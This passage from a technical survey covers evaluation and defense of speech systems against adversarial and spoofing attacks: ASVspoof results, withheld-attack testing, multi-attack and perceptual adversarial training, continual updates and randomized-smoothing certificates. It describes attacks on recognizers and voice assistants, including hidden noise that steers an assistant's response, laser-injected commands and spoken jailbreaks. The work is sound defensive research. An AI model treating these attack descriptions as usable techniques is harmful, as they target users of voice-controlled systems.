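| Winning entry | 0.39% | 30.74% |
| Second-placed entry | 0.54% | 20.02% |
| Organizers' first baseline | 11.04% | 12.73% |
| Organizers' second baseline | 13.54% | 29.44% |

The first baseline made 28 times as many errors as the winner on simulated replays but fewer than half as many on real ones. Nautsch and colleagues think the most likely reason is background noise, which the simulation left out. The exact rooms and devices in the simulated test were withheld from the entrants, but the difference between simulation and reality mattered more.

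### The 2024 edition

*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado et al., 2024) describes a much tougher test. It uses ordinary recordings from many speakers instead of studio speech. The people who made the final attacks could try them on stand-in detectors and adjust them to avoid being caught. Seven of the sixteen attacks also use adversarial filters designed to fool the detector, the verification system or both.

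Two baseline detectors that had done well in earlier editions of the challenge had equal error rates of 29.12% and 36.04%. The best entry restricted to the challenge's own data reached 8.61%. When outside data was allowed, the best entry used a speech model pretrained on other recordings and reached 2.59%.

Judging by their descriptions, half of the sixteen attacks build on a system from the development set, for example by adding a filter to its output, so these are not entirely new. Entrants could also submit up to four times a day during a practice phase and see their results on part of the final test data. Each result gave them a little information about the attacks they weren't supposed to know.

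The equal error rate also overstates performance, because the scorer picks the threshold after seeing the right answers. The winning open entry's scores ran from 0 to 1, all above the threshold that the organizers had fixed in advance, so at that threshold it would have accepted every fake. Rescaling the scores could fix this, but a working product's developers have to set its threshold before the new attack arrives.

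### Audio from outside the laboratory

In *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?*, Müller, Czempin and colleagues (2022) collected 17.2 hours of fake speech imitating 58 politicians and celebrities, all of it already online, and 20.7 hours of real speech by the same people. They rebuilt twelve published detector designs, trained them on ASVspoof 2019 data and tested them on the collected audio, now known as the In-the-Wild dataset.

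The detector that did best in the laboratory had an equal error rate of 1.23% there and 37.15% on the found audio, where guessing would give 50%. Several others did no better than guessing. Müller and colleagues then retrained the detector that had done best on the found audio, adding the ASVspoof attacks reserved for testing to its training data. Its error fell only from 33.9% to 33.1%. They point out that all the ASVspoof 2019 data comes from the same studio recordings, so more of it may add little.

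A detector might do worse on new fakes because they are harder for any detector, or only because they differ from the fakes in its training. The specialist in ImageNet-UA separates these causes for images, and *Harder or Different?* (2024) separates them for fake voices, using four detectors. Both causes contributed to the loss in performance on a set of recordings with various kinds of telephone and compression processing. On In-the-Wild, almost all of the loss occurred because the fakes were different. The detectors could have learned to recognize them, but had learned other cues in training.

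Results have improved greatly since. In *DetectZoo* (2026), the best detector, based on a large pretrained speech model, had an equal error rate of 1.20% on In-the-Wild. But every model tested did much worse on another collection, FoR. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) describes a similar drop on fakes that circulated in 2024, where a standard measure of detection quality fell by about 50% compared with older tests. It also notes that no common test set includes speech from the newest generators.

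### What a good result is worth

A withheld attack stops being unknown when someone publishes it. By November 2026, a commercial detector described in *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) had an equal error rate of 0.14% on ASVspoof 5, and four others were between 0.38% and 0.79%, a large improvement on the 2.59% of 2024. But the attacks had been public for two years by then, and some came from freely available voice-cloning programs, so a builder could easily have included similar speech in the training data. The newer figures are therefore good evidence of how well the detectors handle those sixteen attacks, but weaker evidence of how well they would handle a new one.

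Organizers can slow this down by replacing the attacks regularly and keeping a final set secret. *Joint Optimization of ASV and CM tasks* (2026) describes an entry in the newer WildSpoof challenge that did notably worse on the final set than on an earlier one. The entrant suspected that harder or unseen conditions were the cause.

An overall error rate understates the threat from an attacker who can choose among attacks, because that attacker will use the one the detector handles worst. The detector in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) had an overall equal error rate of 3.60% on ASVspoof 5, but its rates on the sixteen individual attacks ranged from 0.48% to 7.74%. The hardest attack to detect came from YourTTS, a voice-cloning program that had also produced one of the development attacks.

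Stopping every attack in a finite test set proves little. If a tester drew eight attacks at random from a large population of future attacks and a defense stopped all eight, the tester could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 31% of that population would beat it. Real test sets don't support even that claim, because their designers pick attacks that are convenient to run, and real attackers look for whatever the designers left out. A failure is much more informative, because a single one shows that the defense can fail against an unknown attack.

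### A test for voice commands

A withheld-attack test for voice-command systems would have to keep whole families of attack from the defender, not just variations on a familiar one. The suite should include added noise, altered speech features, changes in timing, sounds placed before the command, and attacks through the microphone hardware. Builders need a separate set of attacks for tuning, as in the revised ImageNet-UA, and should test on the final set only once.

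Each attack needs to be tested at several strengths, with listeners confirming that people still understand the command. The test also needs a specialist, which is a recognizer trained on that attack. The tester could divide the share of attack-caused error that a defense removes by the share that the specialist removes, and express the result as a score out of 100. In the 2026 comparison of defended Whisper recognizers, adversarial training removed only 5.9% of the error caused by the feature attack. If a specialist removed 80%, the defense would score about 7, and its poor result would be mostly due to the attack being different from those it was trained on. If the specialist removed only 10%, the defense would score 59, and the attack would be hard to defend against even after training on it. The eight defenses in that comparison apparently didn't include such a specialist, so its results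 can't distinguish between the two cases.

The attacker should also be able to adapt each attack to the defense under test. Some tests have to take place in real rooms with real devices, given what happened to the replay detectors.

Word error rate can understate serious failures in short commands, so evaluators should count how often the system does what the user asked, does something else, or does nothing, both with and without an attack. They should report these results separately for each attack.

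A complete test of this kind may not exist yet. ASVspoof has the best procedure for withholding attacks, but it scores detectors. The Whisper comparison measures transcripts under six attacks, none of which adapted to the defenses and some of which may not have been withheld. Liao and colleagues withheld whole collections of spoken jailbreaks, but they measured refusals, not whether an assistant still carries out the user's own command when someone has tampered with the audio.

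## Training against more kinds of attack

The adversarially trained Whisper recognizers in the 2026 comparison coped fairly well with added noise but failed against altered speech features. One remedy is to train on more kinds of attack. Builders can use several known attacks at once, define the perturbation set by what people can perceive, or add each new attack when it appears. Nearly all the experiments on these methods used image classifiers. They suggest that wider training helps, but mostly against attacks that resemble those used in training.

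### Several known attacks at once

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proposed two ways to train on attacks with different perturbation sets $S_1, \dots, S_n$. The worst-attack objective runs every attack on each training example and keeps only the result with the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{k} \max_{\delta \in S_k} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

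The average objective trains on all the results:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k} \max_{\delta \in S_k} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

If a hiss raises the loss on a recording to 0.5 and a click raises it to 3, the worst-attack objective uses only the click, while the average objective uses both. Both objectives require a full search for every attack, so training on three attacks takes about three times as long as training on one.

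The usual score for such training is union accuracy, the share of inputs that a model gets right no matter which of the attacks the attacker picks. As *S2O* (2026) points out, union accuracy can't exceed accuracy under the most damaging single attack. It can be lower, since different attacks may succeed on different inputs.

In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) merged the separate searches into one. At each step, their method tries one change of each attack type, pulls each result back within the limits for that type, and keeps the one with the highest loss. The search can therefore switch between types partway through. Each step needs only one gradient, plus a quick loss calculation for each type.

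The table gives their results on CIFAR10 photographs, as percentages of images classified correctly.

| Trained on | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| $\ell_2$ only | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| $\ell_1$ only | 73.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| All three, worst attack | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
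| All three, average | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| All three, combined steps | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

Training with combined steps raised union accuracy from 27.5% for the best single-attack network to 47.0%, but lowered accuracy on clean images by nine points. The average objective did better here than the worst-attack objective, although only the latter directly targets union accuracy. On handwritten digits, the worst-attack objective did better. Combined steps did best on both datasets, but a builder can't know in advance which of the two objectives will work better.

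The network in the $\ell_1$ row kept 69.1% accuracy under the gradient search used in its training, but only 8.4% under a search it hadn't trained on, which needs no gradients and stays inside the same set. Training on more sets doesn't help if the search used in training misses weak points within each one.

Later work has tried to reduce the computation that union training needs or make it more effective. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes methods that pick one attack at a time, either with fixed probabilities or more often for attacks that the model handles badly. The overhead still becomes significant when there are many attacks. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, train one network on $\ell_1$ attacks and another on $\ell_\infty$ attacks, then find a curve of intermediate networks between their weights. Layers from several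 points on the curve become "experts", and a small router picks one for each input. An attacker may try to steer the router toward a weak expert, so Zhang and Wang admit only experts that do reasonably well under every attack. Their method raised union accuracy by 2.37 percentage points on one image collection and 2.13 on another, compared with the best earlier method they tested. They measured union accuracy only on attack types used in training, so the gain does not show whether the method helps against unknown kinds of change.

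### A proved trade-off

Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some data no model can resist two attacks at once. In their theorem, an input has $d+1$ numbers and a label $y$ that is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The first number, $x_0$, equals $y$ with some fixed probability of at least one half, and $-y$ otherwise. The other $d$ numbers are independent and normally distributed, with mean $y\eta$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta = \alpha/\sqrt{d}$ for some positive constant $\alpha$. One attacker has an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $2\eta$, and another has an $\ell_1$ limit of 2. If $R_\infty(f)$ and $R_1(f)$ are a model's error rates under these attackers, then every model $f$ satisfies

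$$\frac{R_\infty(f) + R_1(f)}{2} \ge \frac{1}{2}$$

A model that ignores its input and always answers +1 does just as well.

Suppose $d$ is 10,000 and $\eta$ is 0.02. A model that adds up the 10,000 small numbers is right 97.7% of the time without an attack, because the total is typically around 200 or −200. The $\ell_1$ attacker can move that total by only 2, but the $\ell_\infty$ attacker can shift every number by 0.04, which moves the total by 400 and turns a typical 200 into −200. A model that uses only $x_0$ resists the $\ell_\infty$ attacker, because a shift of 0.04 can't turn +1 into −1, but the $\ell_1$ attacker can change $x_0$ by 2 and reverse it.

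The trade-off holds for every possible model, not only for models that add up weighted inputs, as in the earlier example with 100 inputs. If the $\ell_\infty$ attacker shifts the small numbers of a +1 input down by $2\eta$, they look exactly like those of a −1 input, while $x_0$ still points to +1. If the $\ell_1$ attacker starts with a −1 input and reverses $x_0$, the result follows the same distribution as the input altered by the $\ell_\infty$ attacker. No model can tell the two cases apart, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other.

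The proof depends on this particular distribution and on both attackers being strong enough for the reversals. Tramèr and Boneh caution that real data is far more complex, so the theorem doesn't show that speech recognizers face the same limit. They also proved a similar result for $\ell_\infty$ noise combined with small rotations and shifts, under slightly different assumptions.

On real photographs, the trade-off was much milder. Networks that were each trained on one attack reached 71.0% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks and 66.2% under $\ell_1$ attacks. Without a trade-off, a single network could therefore have reached a union accuracy of 66.2%, but the best one reached 61.1%. Its clean accuracy was 91.2%, compared with 95.7% for ordinary training and 92.0% for training on $\ell_\infty$ attacks alone, so most of the drop in clean accuracy came from adversarial training itself.

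Training on three attacks worked less well on handwritten digits, where union accuracy was only about 52%. The network's first layer had learned to filter out pixel changes below the $\ell_\infty$ limit. A larger change to a single pixel could still pass through, but the gradient searches used in training didn't find it because the gradient below the limit was zero. Quantization hides weaknesses from an attacker's search in the same way.

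### Attacks outside the union

Maini and colleagues trained a digit classifier on $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks and tested it on $\ell_2$ attacks. Its $\ell_2$ accuracy was only 2% lower than when training included all three. This result is less encouraging than it seems, because the $\ell_2$ attacks overlapped heavily with those used in training. The $\ell_2$ limit was 2, while the training limits were 10 for $\ell_1$ and 0.3 for $\ell_\infty$. If an $\ell_2$ change of size 2 alters $k$ pixels equally, it falls within the $\ell_1$ limit when $k$ is 25 or less and within the $\ell_\infty$ limit when $k$ is 45 or more. Among equal changes of this size, only those to between 26 and 44 pixels exceed both limits, though some unequal changes do too. The test also used a gradient search, which can miss weaknesses in digit classifiers.

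Attacks that differ more from the training did far more damage. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) trained a CIFAR10 network on the average of four attacks: $\ell_\infty$ noise, $\ell_2$ noise, small movements of pixels and changes of color. Under the strongest attack they designed, which can combine any changes that are hard to see, accuracy was 1.1%, compared with 0.3% after training on $\ell_2$ noise alone, so the three extra attacks hardly helped. Kaufmann and colleagues similarly found that adding $\ell_\infty$ attacks to $\ell_2$ training barely changed the average score under withheld attacks on ImageNet-UA.

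An attacker can mix two known kinds of change instead of finding a new one. Tramèr and Boneh tested mixtures of noise and rotation, using for example 40% of the allowed noise and 60% of the allowed rotation. This lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on photographs and from 83.8% to 62.6% on digits, although the networks had trained on both attacks separately. Mixing $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ noise lowered accuracy much less, as they had predicted from their analysis of linear models. Someone attacking a voice assistant could similarly combine a faint hiss with a slight change in timing.

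More recent studies still find some benefit from training on varied attacks. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) trained detectors of manipulated images on all but one of several attacks. Training on more attacks improved resistance to unseen ones, but the benefit depended heavily on how well the training data matched the test data. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) train separate copies of a network on clean images, $\ell_\infty$ attacks and $\ell_2$ attacks, and periodically restart all the copies from an average of their weights. They report that the combined network also transfers well to unseen perturbations.

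For voice systems, the closest evidence comes from Liao and colleagues' defense against spoken jailbreaks, which kept most of its average benefit against withheld collections of attacks. TransferBreaker widens the training differently, by computing the same kind of noise from two models. This prepares a speech recognizer for an unknown surrogate model, but not for an unknown kind of change to the audio.

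### A set based on what people can see

Laidlaw and colleagues tried to avoid listing attacks. Most attackers want their changes to go unnoticed, so a network that resisted every change people can't see would resist many attacks that nobody has thought of yet. No formula describes exactly which changes people can't see, so they approximated this set with a learned distance called LPIPS.

To compute the distance, a program feeds both images to a neural network and collects the numbers that its layers produce. It rescales these so that large layers don't dominate, which gives a list $\phi(x)$ for each image, and then takes the $\ell_2$ distance between the lists:

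$$d(x, x') = \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert_2$$

The perturbation set contains every image within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original. To check that this distance matches human vision, the researchers asked people on a crowdsourcing platform whether the two images in a pair were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. The average distance for each attack correlated strongly (0.94) with how often people noticed a difference. The study also let the researchers compare different kinds of attack at about the same visibility, but speech researchers have no such common scale.

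Projected gradient descent (PGD) is awkward with this distance, because pulling an image back to the limit means solving another hard problem. The training attack therefore uses a penalty:

$$\max_{x'} \; L(\theta, x', y) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; d(x, x') - \varepsilon\big)$$

The second term is zero within the limit, so the search only raises the loss there. Beyond the limit, the term penalizes any extra distance. In tests, the attack adjusts $\lambda$ until the result is within the limit. Training skips that step to save time, so some examples end up slightly outside the limit.

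The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. The union covers five attacks: $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$, pixel movement, recoloring and changes to the JPEG encoding. Perceptual training used none of them.

| Trained on | Clean | Average over unseen attacks | Union of five | Strongest perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 89.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
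| $\ell_\infty$ | 81.7 | 11.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| $\ell_2$ | 75.3 | 31.5 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| One of the five at random | 78.6 | – | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Perceptual attacks | 72.6 | 46.4 | 32.5 | 2.4 |

Perceptual training had by far the best union accuracy. Its clean accuracy was 16.5 points lower than with ordinary training, but less than three points lower than with $\ell_2$ training. Perceptual training takes about as long as training on a single attack, and on CIFAR10 it took a quarter of the time needed to train on all four attacks in that test.

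The last column shows that the network still failed on almost every image when the attacker searched the perceptual set thoroughly. A better definition of the set helps the builder choose which changes to train on, but it doesn't make the network resist them all. The gains came against weaker attacks whose changes lie mostly inside the set. Perceptual training prepares a model for unknown kinds of change, provided that people can't notice them. A sticker on a road sign, for example, is outside the set because it is easy to see.

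The learned distance may explain only part of the improvement. Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, kept the penalty method but replaced LPIPS with the plain $\ell_2$ size of the change. Average accuracy under unseen attacks was 5.9 points higher on CIFAR10 and 3.2 points higher on ImageNet-100 than with the best competing methods, at similar clean accuracy. They argue that LPIPS gives too little weight to the background of an image, so attacks in training concentrate their changes there. The penalty method also makes larger changes to images that the network classifies confidently, whereas PGD changes all images by about the same amount. Varying the size of the change in this way may matter more than modeling human vision accurately.

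### A set based on what people can hear

Laidlaw and colleagues suggested extending their method to audio, though they tested it only on images. The most direct version for speech would use masking. In every short window of a recording, each frequency has a threshold below which a listener can't hear an added sound. If $P_\delta(t,f)$ is the power of the change at time $t$ and frequency $f$, and $T_x(t,f)$ is the threshold for recording $x$, the set would be

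$$\mathcal{S}(x) = \{\delta : P_\delta(t,f) \le T_x(t,f) \text{ for all } t \text{ and } f\}$$

The threshold depends on the ear's sensitivity at each frequency and on how much the speech masks other sounds. A loud vowel can hide a hiss that would be noticeable in the pause after it, so the training attack could make large changes during the vowel and almost none in the pause.

Speech researchers already know how to attack within such limits. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* describes earlier attacks that use masking and also withstand playback conditions, and Szurley and Kolter steered their attack toward masked frequencies. Training would have to search for such an attack on every recording, which could take a lot of computing. Protopopov gave up on trying to hide an over-the-air attack better because it took too much computing.

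A masking set also leaves out changes that nobody would hear. In the earlier example of a slightly delayed 500 Hz tone, the change has twice the amplitude of the tone. That makes it 6 decibels louder than the sound that would have to mask it, so the set excludes the delay. It excludes slight changes in timing or pitch for the same reason, and almost certainly excludes the changes made by the attack that resynthesizes speech from altered features.

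A learned distance could handle these cases better. It would compare what a speech network computes from two recordings, so versions with slightly different timing might count as close. The feature attack already limits its changes in a speech model's feature space, so a set defined by this distance could probably include many of that attack's recordings. But the builder would need to check the distance with listening tests, because a network may be insensitive to sounds that people hear clearly.

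Even a perfect model of hearing would miss some attacks. The burst of static that stops Whisper from transcribing is audible, but a listener might not suspect an attack. A laser command is silent in the room, but the microphone records it as a complete spoken sentence, so a limit on how different the recordings sound would exclude it.

### Adding attacks as they appear

If builders can't prepare for every attack, they can train the model on the attacks known at launch, then fine-tune it briefly whenever a new one is discovered. Dai and colleagues call this continual robust training in their 2025 paper. The paper's main test started with $\ell_2$ noise and added pixel movement, $\ell_\infty$ noise and recoloring, in that order.

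The danger is that each update erases earlier protection. They reduce this with the penalty that had improved resistance to unknown attacks in initial training:

$$\lambda \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{x' \in C(x_i)} \lVert h(x') - h(x_i) \rVert_2$$

Here $m$ is the number of training examples, $C(x_i)$ is the set of versions of $x_i$ that the current training attack can produce, and $h$ gives the network's score for each class. The penalty keeps the scores for an attacked image close to those for the clean one, while the earlier variation penalty compares two attacked versions with each other.

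The table shows the percentage of images that two CIFAR10 networks classified correctly over the sequence. Each update to the first network used only the newest attack and no penalty. The second network was trained with the penalty, and each batch used one known attack, with attacks chosen more often if the network was doing badly against them.

| Latest known attack | Updates | Clean | $\ell_2$ | Pixel movement | $\ell_\infty$ | Recoloring | Union of four |
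|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | Newest only | 91.17 | 69.70 | 2.08 | 28.41 | 44.94 | 1.24 |
| $\ell_2$ | Mixed, penalty | 89.43 | 69.84 | 48.23 | 34.00 | 65.46 | 31.27 |
| Pixel movement | Newest only | 80.89 | 45.45 | 54.50 | 6.09 | 41.98 | 5.87 |
| Pixel movement | Mixed, penalty | 86.03 | 59.18 | 65.14 | 15.36 | 63.31 | 15.29 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | Newest only | 87.99 | 70.53 | 11.17 | 41.63 | 63.46 | 7.74 |
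| $\ell_\infty$ | Mixed, penalty | 86.57 | 67.99 | 61.55 | 36.59 | 72.16 | 35.52 |
| Recoloring | Newest only | 90.41 | 66.47 | 3.93 | 29.60 | 69.03 | 2.49 |
| Recoloring | Mixed, penalty | 87.62 | 68.14 | 58.50 | 36.39 | 72.35 | 34.92 |

The network updated only on the newest attack lost nearly all its protection against pixel movement, falling from 54.50% to 3.93% after two more updates. The other network kept most of its protection against each earlier attack and ended less than two points lower on clean images than it started.

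An update can also weaken a model against attacks that nobody has discovered yet. After the second network trained on pixel movement, its accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ noise, still unknown at that stage, fell from 34.00% to 15.36%, and its union accuracy over all four attacks halved. A builder who tested only known attacks would have thought the update succeeded. Union accuracy recovered only after $\ell_\infty$ noise was added to the training.

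Dai and colleagues also compared the final network with networks trained from scratch on all four attacks.

| Method | Clean | Average of four | Union of four | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, worst attack | 84.30% | 54.18% | 37.44% | 61.09 hours |
| From scratch, average | 87.77% | 54.50% | 30.39% | 51.55 hours |
| From scratch, random attack | 86.32% | 54.27% | 30.76% | 13.15 hours |
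| Continual, with penalty | 87.62% | 58.85% | 34.92% | 26.86 hours |

Continual training had the best average accuracy, but the slowest method still had the best union accuracy. Choosing attacks at random took half as long as the whole continual sequence. But after a new attack appears, the time to the next safe version matters more than the total, and the last continual update took only 3.35 hours. Random choice is also unreliable. In Laidlaw and colleagues' test with the same four kinds of attack but a larger $\ell_2$ limit, its union accuracy was 0.7%.

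Fine-tuning's advantage over retraining may not hold for speech. On two other image collections, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, training from scratch gave better results than fine-tuning, and Dai and colleagues leave open which approach is better in general. The order in which attacks appear, which a builder can't control, also seems to matter.

### Planning for recovery

In *Position*, which helped motivate this work, Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) argue that a single model is unlikely to withstand all future attacks, so builders should plan how a deployed system will recover. They call a defense resilient if it keeps its protection against earlier attacks, offers some protection against a new one, soon returns to a strict error limit, and stays accurate on clean inputs throughout.

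Continual training is not enough for resilience in this sense. It assumes that the builder knows how the new attack works and can generate fresh examples of it, while a resilient defense has to learn from the attacked inputs it meets in use. The period of failure also starts when the attacker gains the new method, not when the defender finds out about it, so an attack that stays secret for a year would count as a year of failure.

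To train a voice assistant on recordings of real attacks, the manufacturer would have to find them among ordinary recognition errors and work out what each user said. The training might protect only against those recordings, because the attacker could compute new ones on the updated recognizer. Adversarial training avoids this problem by generating new attacks as the recognizer's weights change, but this requires knowing the attack method.

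Recovery also competes with prevention for money and staff, as *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) points out for computer security in general. In Dai and colleagues' 2025 experiments, the penalty increased the initial training time from 8.68 to 17.17 hours but gave the first update a much better starting point.

Retraining does not help against some attacks, such as commands sent by laser, because the recognizer already transcribes them correctly. Until the manufacturer can change the hardware, it would have to respond another way, such as by requiring a PIN before the smart speaker unlocks a door.

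## What can be guaranteed, and when to refuse a command

A mathematical proof can protect a recognizer against attacks nobody has invented yet, whereas builders can retrain it only against attacks someone has already discovered. If a builder proves that no change in a perturbation set alters the system's answer, every attack that stays inside the set will fail.

The proof doesn't cover anything outside the set, such as louder noise, a shift in timing or a command sent by laser. It also doesn't guarantee that the answer is right, only that it stays the same. If a laser makes the microphone register "unlock the front door", a proof for that recording would guarantee only that the system still recognizes that command when a little noise is added.

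### A guarantee from random noise

In 2019, most ways of proving robustness didn't scale to large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, improved one that did. Randomized smoothing makes many copies of an input, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If $f$ is the original classifier, the smoothed classifier is

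$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x + \varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the typical size of the noise on each sample. Suppose $f$ gives the most common answer with probability at least $p_A$ and every other answer with probability at most $p_B$. Then no change with an $\ell_2$ size below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

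can alter the output of $g$. The function $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ gives the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. It is 0 for a probability of one half and about 1.28 for 0.9.

The theorem works because a small change hardly affects the distribution of noisy copies. The noisy versions of an attacked recording are mostly ones that the clean recording could also have produced, so the classifier can't treat the two groups very differently. With only two possible answers, Cohen and colleagues showed that the probability of the original answer is still at least

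$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

after a change $\delta$. The answer holds as long as this is above one half.

The theorem assumes nothing about how $f$ works, so it applies to a network of any size. $R$ is also the largest bound that a builder can prove from the probabilities alone, because for any change larger than $R$, some classifier has the same probabilities on the clean input but gives a different answer after the change.

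One smoothed network classified 67% of ImageNet photographs correctly. For 49% of the photographs, its answer was correct and guaranteed to stay the same under any change up to an $\ell_2$ size of 0.5. Each guarantee had a 0.1% chance of being wrong, because the builder has to estimate the probabilities from a sample of noisy copies.

### How small the guaranteed change is

Take a one-second keyword clip of 16,000 samples, scaled from −1 to 1. With noise of 0.01 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is

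$$R = \frac{0.01}{2}\,\big(1.2816 + 1.2816\big) \approx 0.0128$$

An attacker who spreads a change of this size evenly over the clip can alter each sample by only $0.0128/\sqrt{16{,}000}$, or about 0.0001. That is a tenth of the 0.001 that Prescott and colleagues allowed their attacker in recent speech tests. If the slightly delayed tone described earlier lasted the whole second, it would differ from the original by about 7,000 times as much as the guarantee allows, even though the two sound the same.

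Guaranteeing protection against the 0.001 attack would require noise of about 0.1 and a classifier that is still right 90% of the time despite that noise. In typical speech recordings, the noise would be louder than the speech.

In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) computed certificates for real one-second keyword clips with 12 possible answers. They scaled each clip to the same average power, so their radii aren't directly comparable with the one above, but the loudness figures are easy to interpret.

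| Noise $\sigma$ | Correct, with a guarantee | Median radius | Guaranteed change, relative to the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 92.25% | 0.0080 | −84.0 dB |
| 0.005 | 92.55% | 0.0160 | −78.0 dB |
| 0.01 | 92.65% | 0.0320 | −71.9 dB |
| 0.02 | 92.10% | 0.0640 | −65.9 dB |

At a noise level of 0.01, the typical guarantee covers changes of up to about one four-thousandth of the clip's amplitude, and real attacks are much louder than that.

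The median radius is 3.2 times $\sigma$ in every row because that is the most the test could certify. With $n$ noisy copies and a permitted error chance $\alpha$, the radius can't exceed $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/n})$, even if every copy gets the same answer. Park and colleagues used 10,000 copies and an error chance of 0.001. Reaching five times $\sigma$ would take about 24 million copies. Adding more noise would enlarge the guarantee with less computation. Accuracy barely fell between the first row and the last, so this classifier would probably have stayed accurate with more noise.

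A certificate also depends on where the builder adds the noise. If the builder adds it to sound features, the certificate covers changes to those features, and its radius does not convert directly into a limit on changes to the recording. If the software clips the recording after adding noise, the certificate applies to the classifier and the clipping together. In one test, clipping reduced certified accuracy, the share of keywords classified correctly with a guarantee, from 92.25% to 80.05%.

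### Certificates for voices and spoken dialogue

*Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations* (Korzh, Karimov and colleagues, 2025) adapts smoothing to systems that recognize who is speaking. Its certificates cover sounds added to a recording, up to a size limit. A cloned voice isn't made by adding a small sound to a recording, and *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models* (2026) notes that existing certificates generally can't cover synthetic speech.

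*Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) describes a newer defense for an assistant that listens and talks at the same time. Before this training, noise hidden beneath the user's speech made the assistant give the attacker's chosen response in 91.7% of trials. Training the model with random noise added to both the audio and the model's compressed version of it reduced the rate to 8.3%, even though the attacker knew the defense. Standard adversarial training reduced it to 19.4%.

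The 8.3% success rate is a measured result, while the certificate applies to a separate, slower version of the system that takes a vote over 1,000 noisy copies of the input. Even the largest certified change corresponds to sound 26 decibels below the attackers' limit, or about a twentieth of the amplitude. Shamsaie and Modarressi describe the certificate as a minimum that measured robustness far exceeds. But the training noise followed the same model of hearing that limited the attacks, so the low success rate may not hold for other kinds of attack.

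### Smoothing a whole transcript

Voting is easy with 12 keywords but hard with sentences. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, found that 100 noisy copies of one recording typically gave 100 different transcripts, so no transcript won the vote. They instead used ROVER, which lines up the transcripts and chooses the most common word at each position. They also fine-tuned the recognizer, DeepSpeech 2, on noisy speech.

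Adding noise of 0.01 raised the recognizer's word error rate (WER) on clean speech from 9.7% to 27%. Fine-tuning lowered it to 11%, and adding a vote over 16 transcripts lowered it to 9%.

The researchers then ran Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack on 100 recordings, adapting it to the defense by averaging gradients over 16 random draws. The attack had no limit on the size of the noise and searched for the quietest noise that worked.

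| Defense | WER, no attack | Attack noise, relative to the speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | −27 dB |
| MP3 compression | 9% | −16 dB |
| Smoothing, noise of 0.01 | 11% | −14 dB |
| Smoothing, noise of 0.02 | 14% | −8 dB |

The attack still produced nearly the exact target phrase every time, but against the stronger defense it needed noise with about nine times the amplitude, which people in the room would hear. Attacks meant only to spoil the transcript also had to be much louder. Noise 25 decibels below the speech made the undefended recognizer useless, while the defended versions failed that badly only when the noise was 10 to 15 decibels below the speech.

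None of these figures is a guarantee, since a better attack might succeed with quieter noise. Olivier and Raj did prove a separate result. Let $f$ now be the recognizer with random noise added to its input, and let $s$ be a reference sentence. If

$$\mathbb{P}\big[\text{WER}(f(x), s) < k\big] \ge p > 0.5$$

then for every change $\delta$ smaller than $R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(1-p)\big)$,

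$$\mathbb{P}\big[\text{WER}(f(x+\delta), s) < k\big] > 0.5$$

For "turn off the kitchen light", setting $k$ to 20% rules out even one wrong word. With noise of 0.01 and $p$ at 0.9, the radius is again 0.0128. For a one-second command at the speech levels in the data, the largest change the guarantee covers is roughly 50 decibels below the speech, far quieter than the −14 decibels that the attack needed.

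Olivier and Raj say such guarantees are very hard to compute in practice, because each one takes thousands of passes through a large recognizer. A system with a short list of commands can avoid the problem by treating each command as one class and voting on the whole command.

### One proof for several kinds of limit

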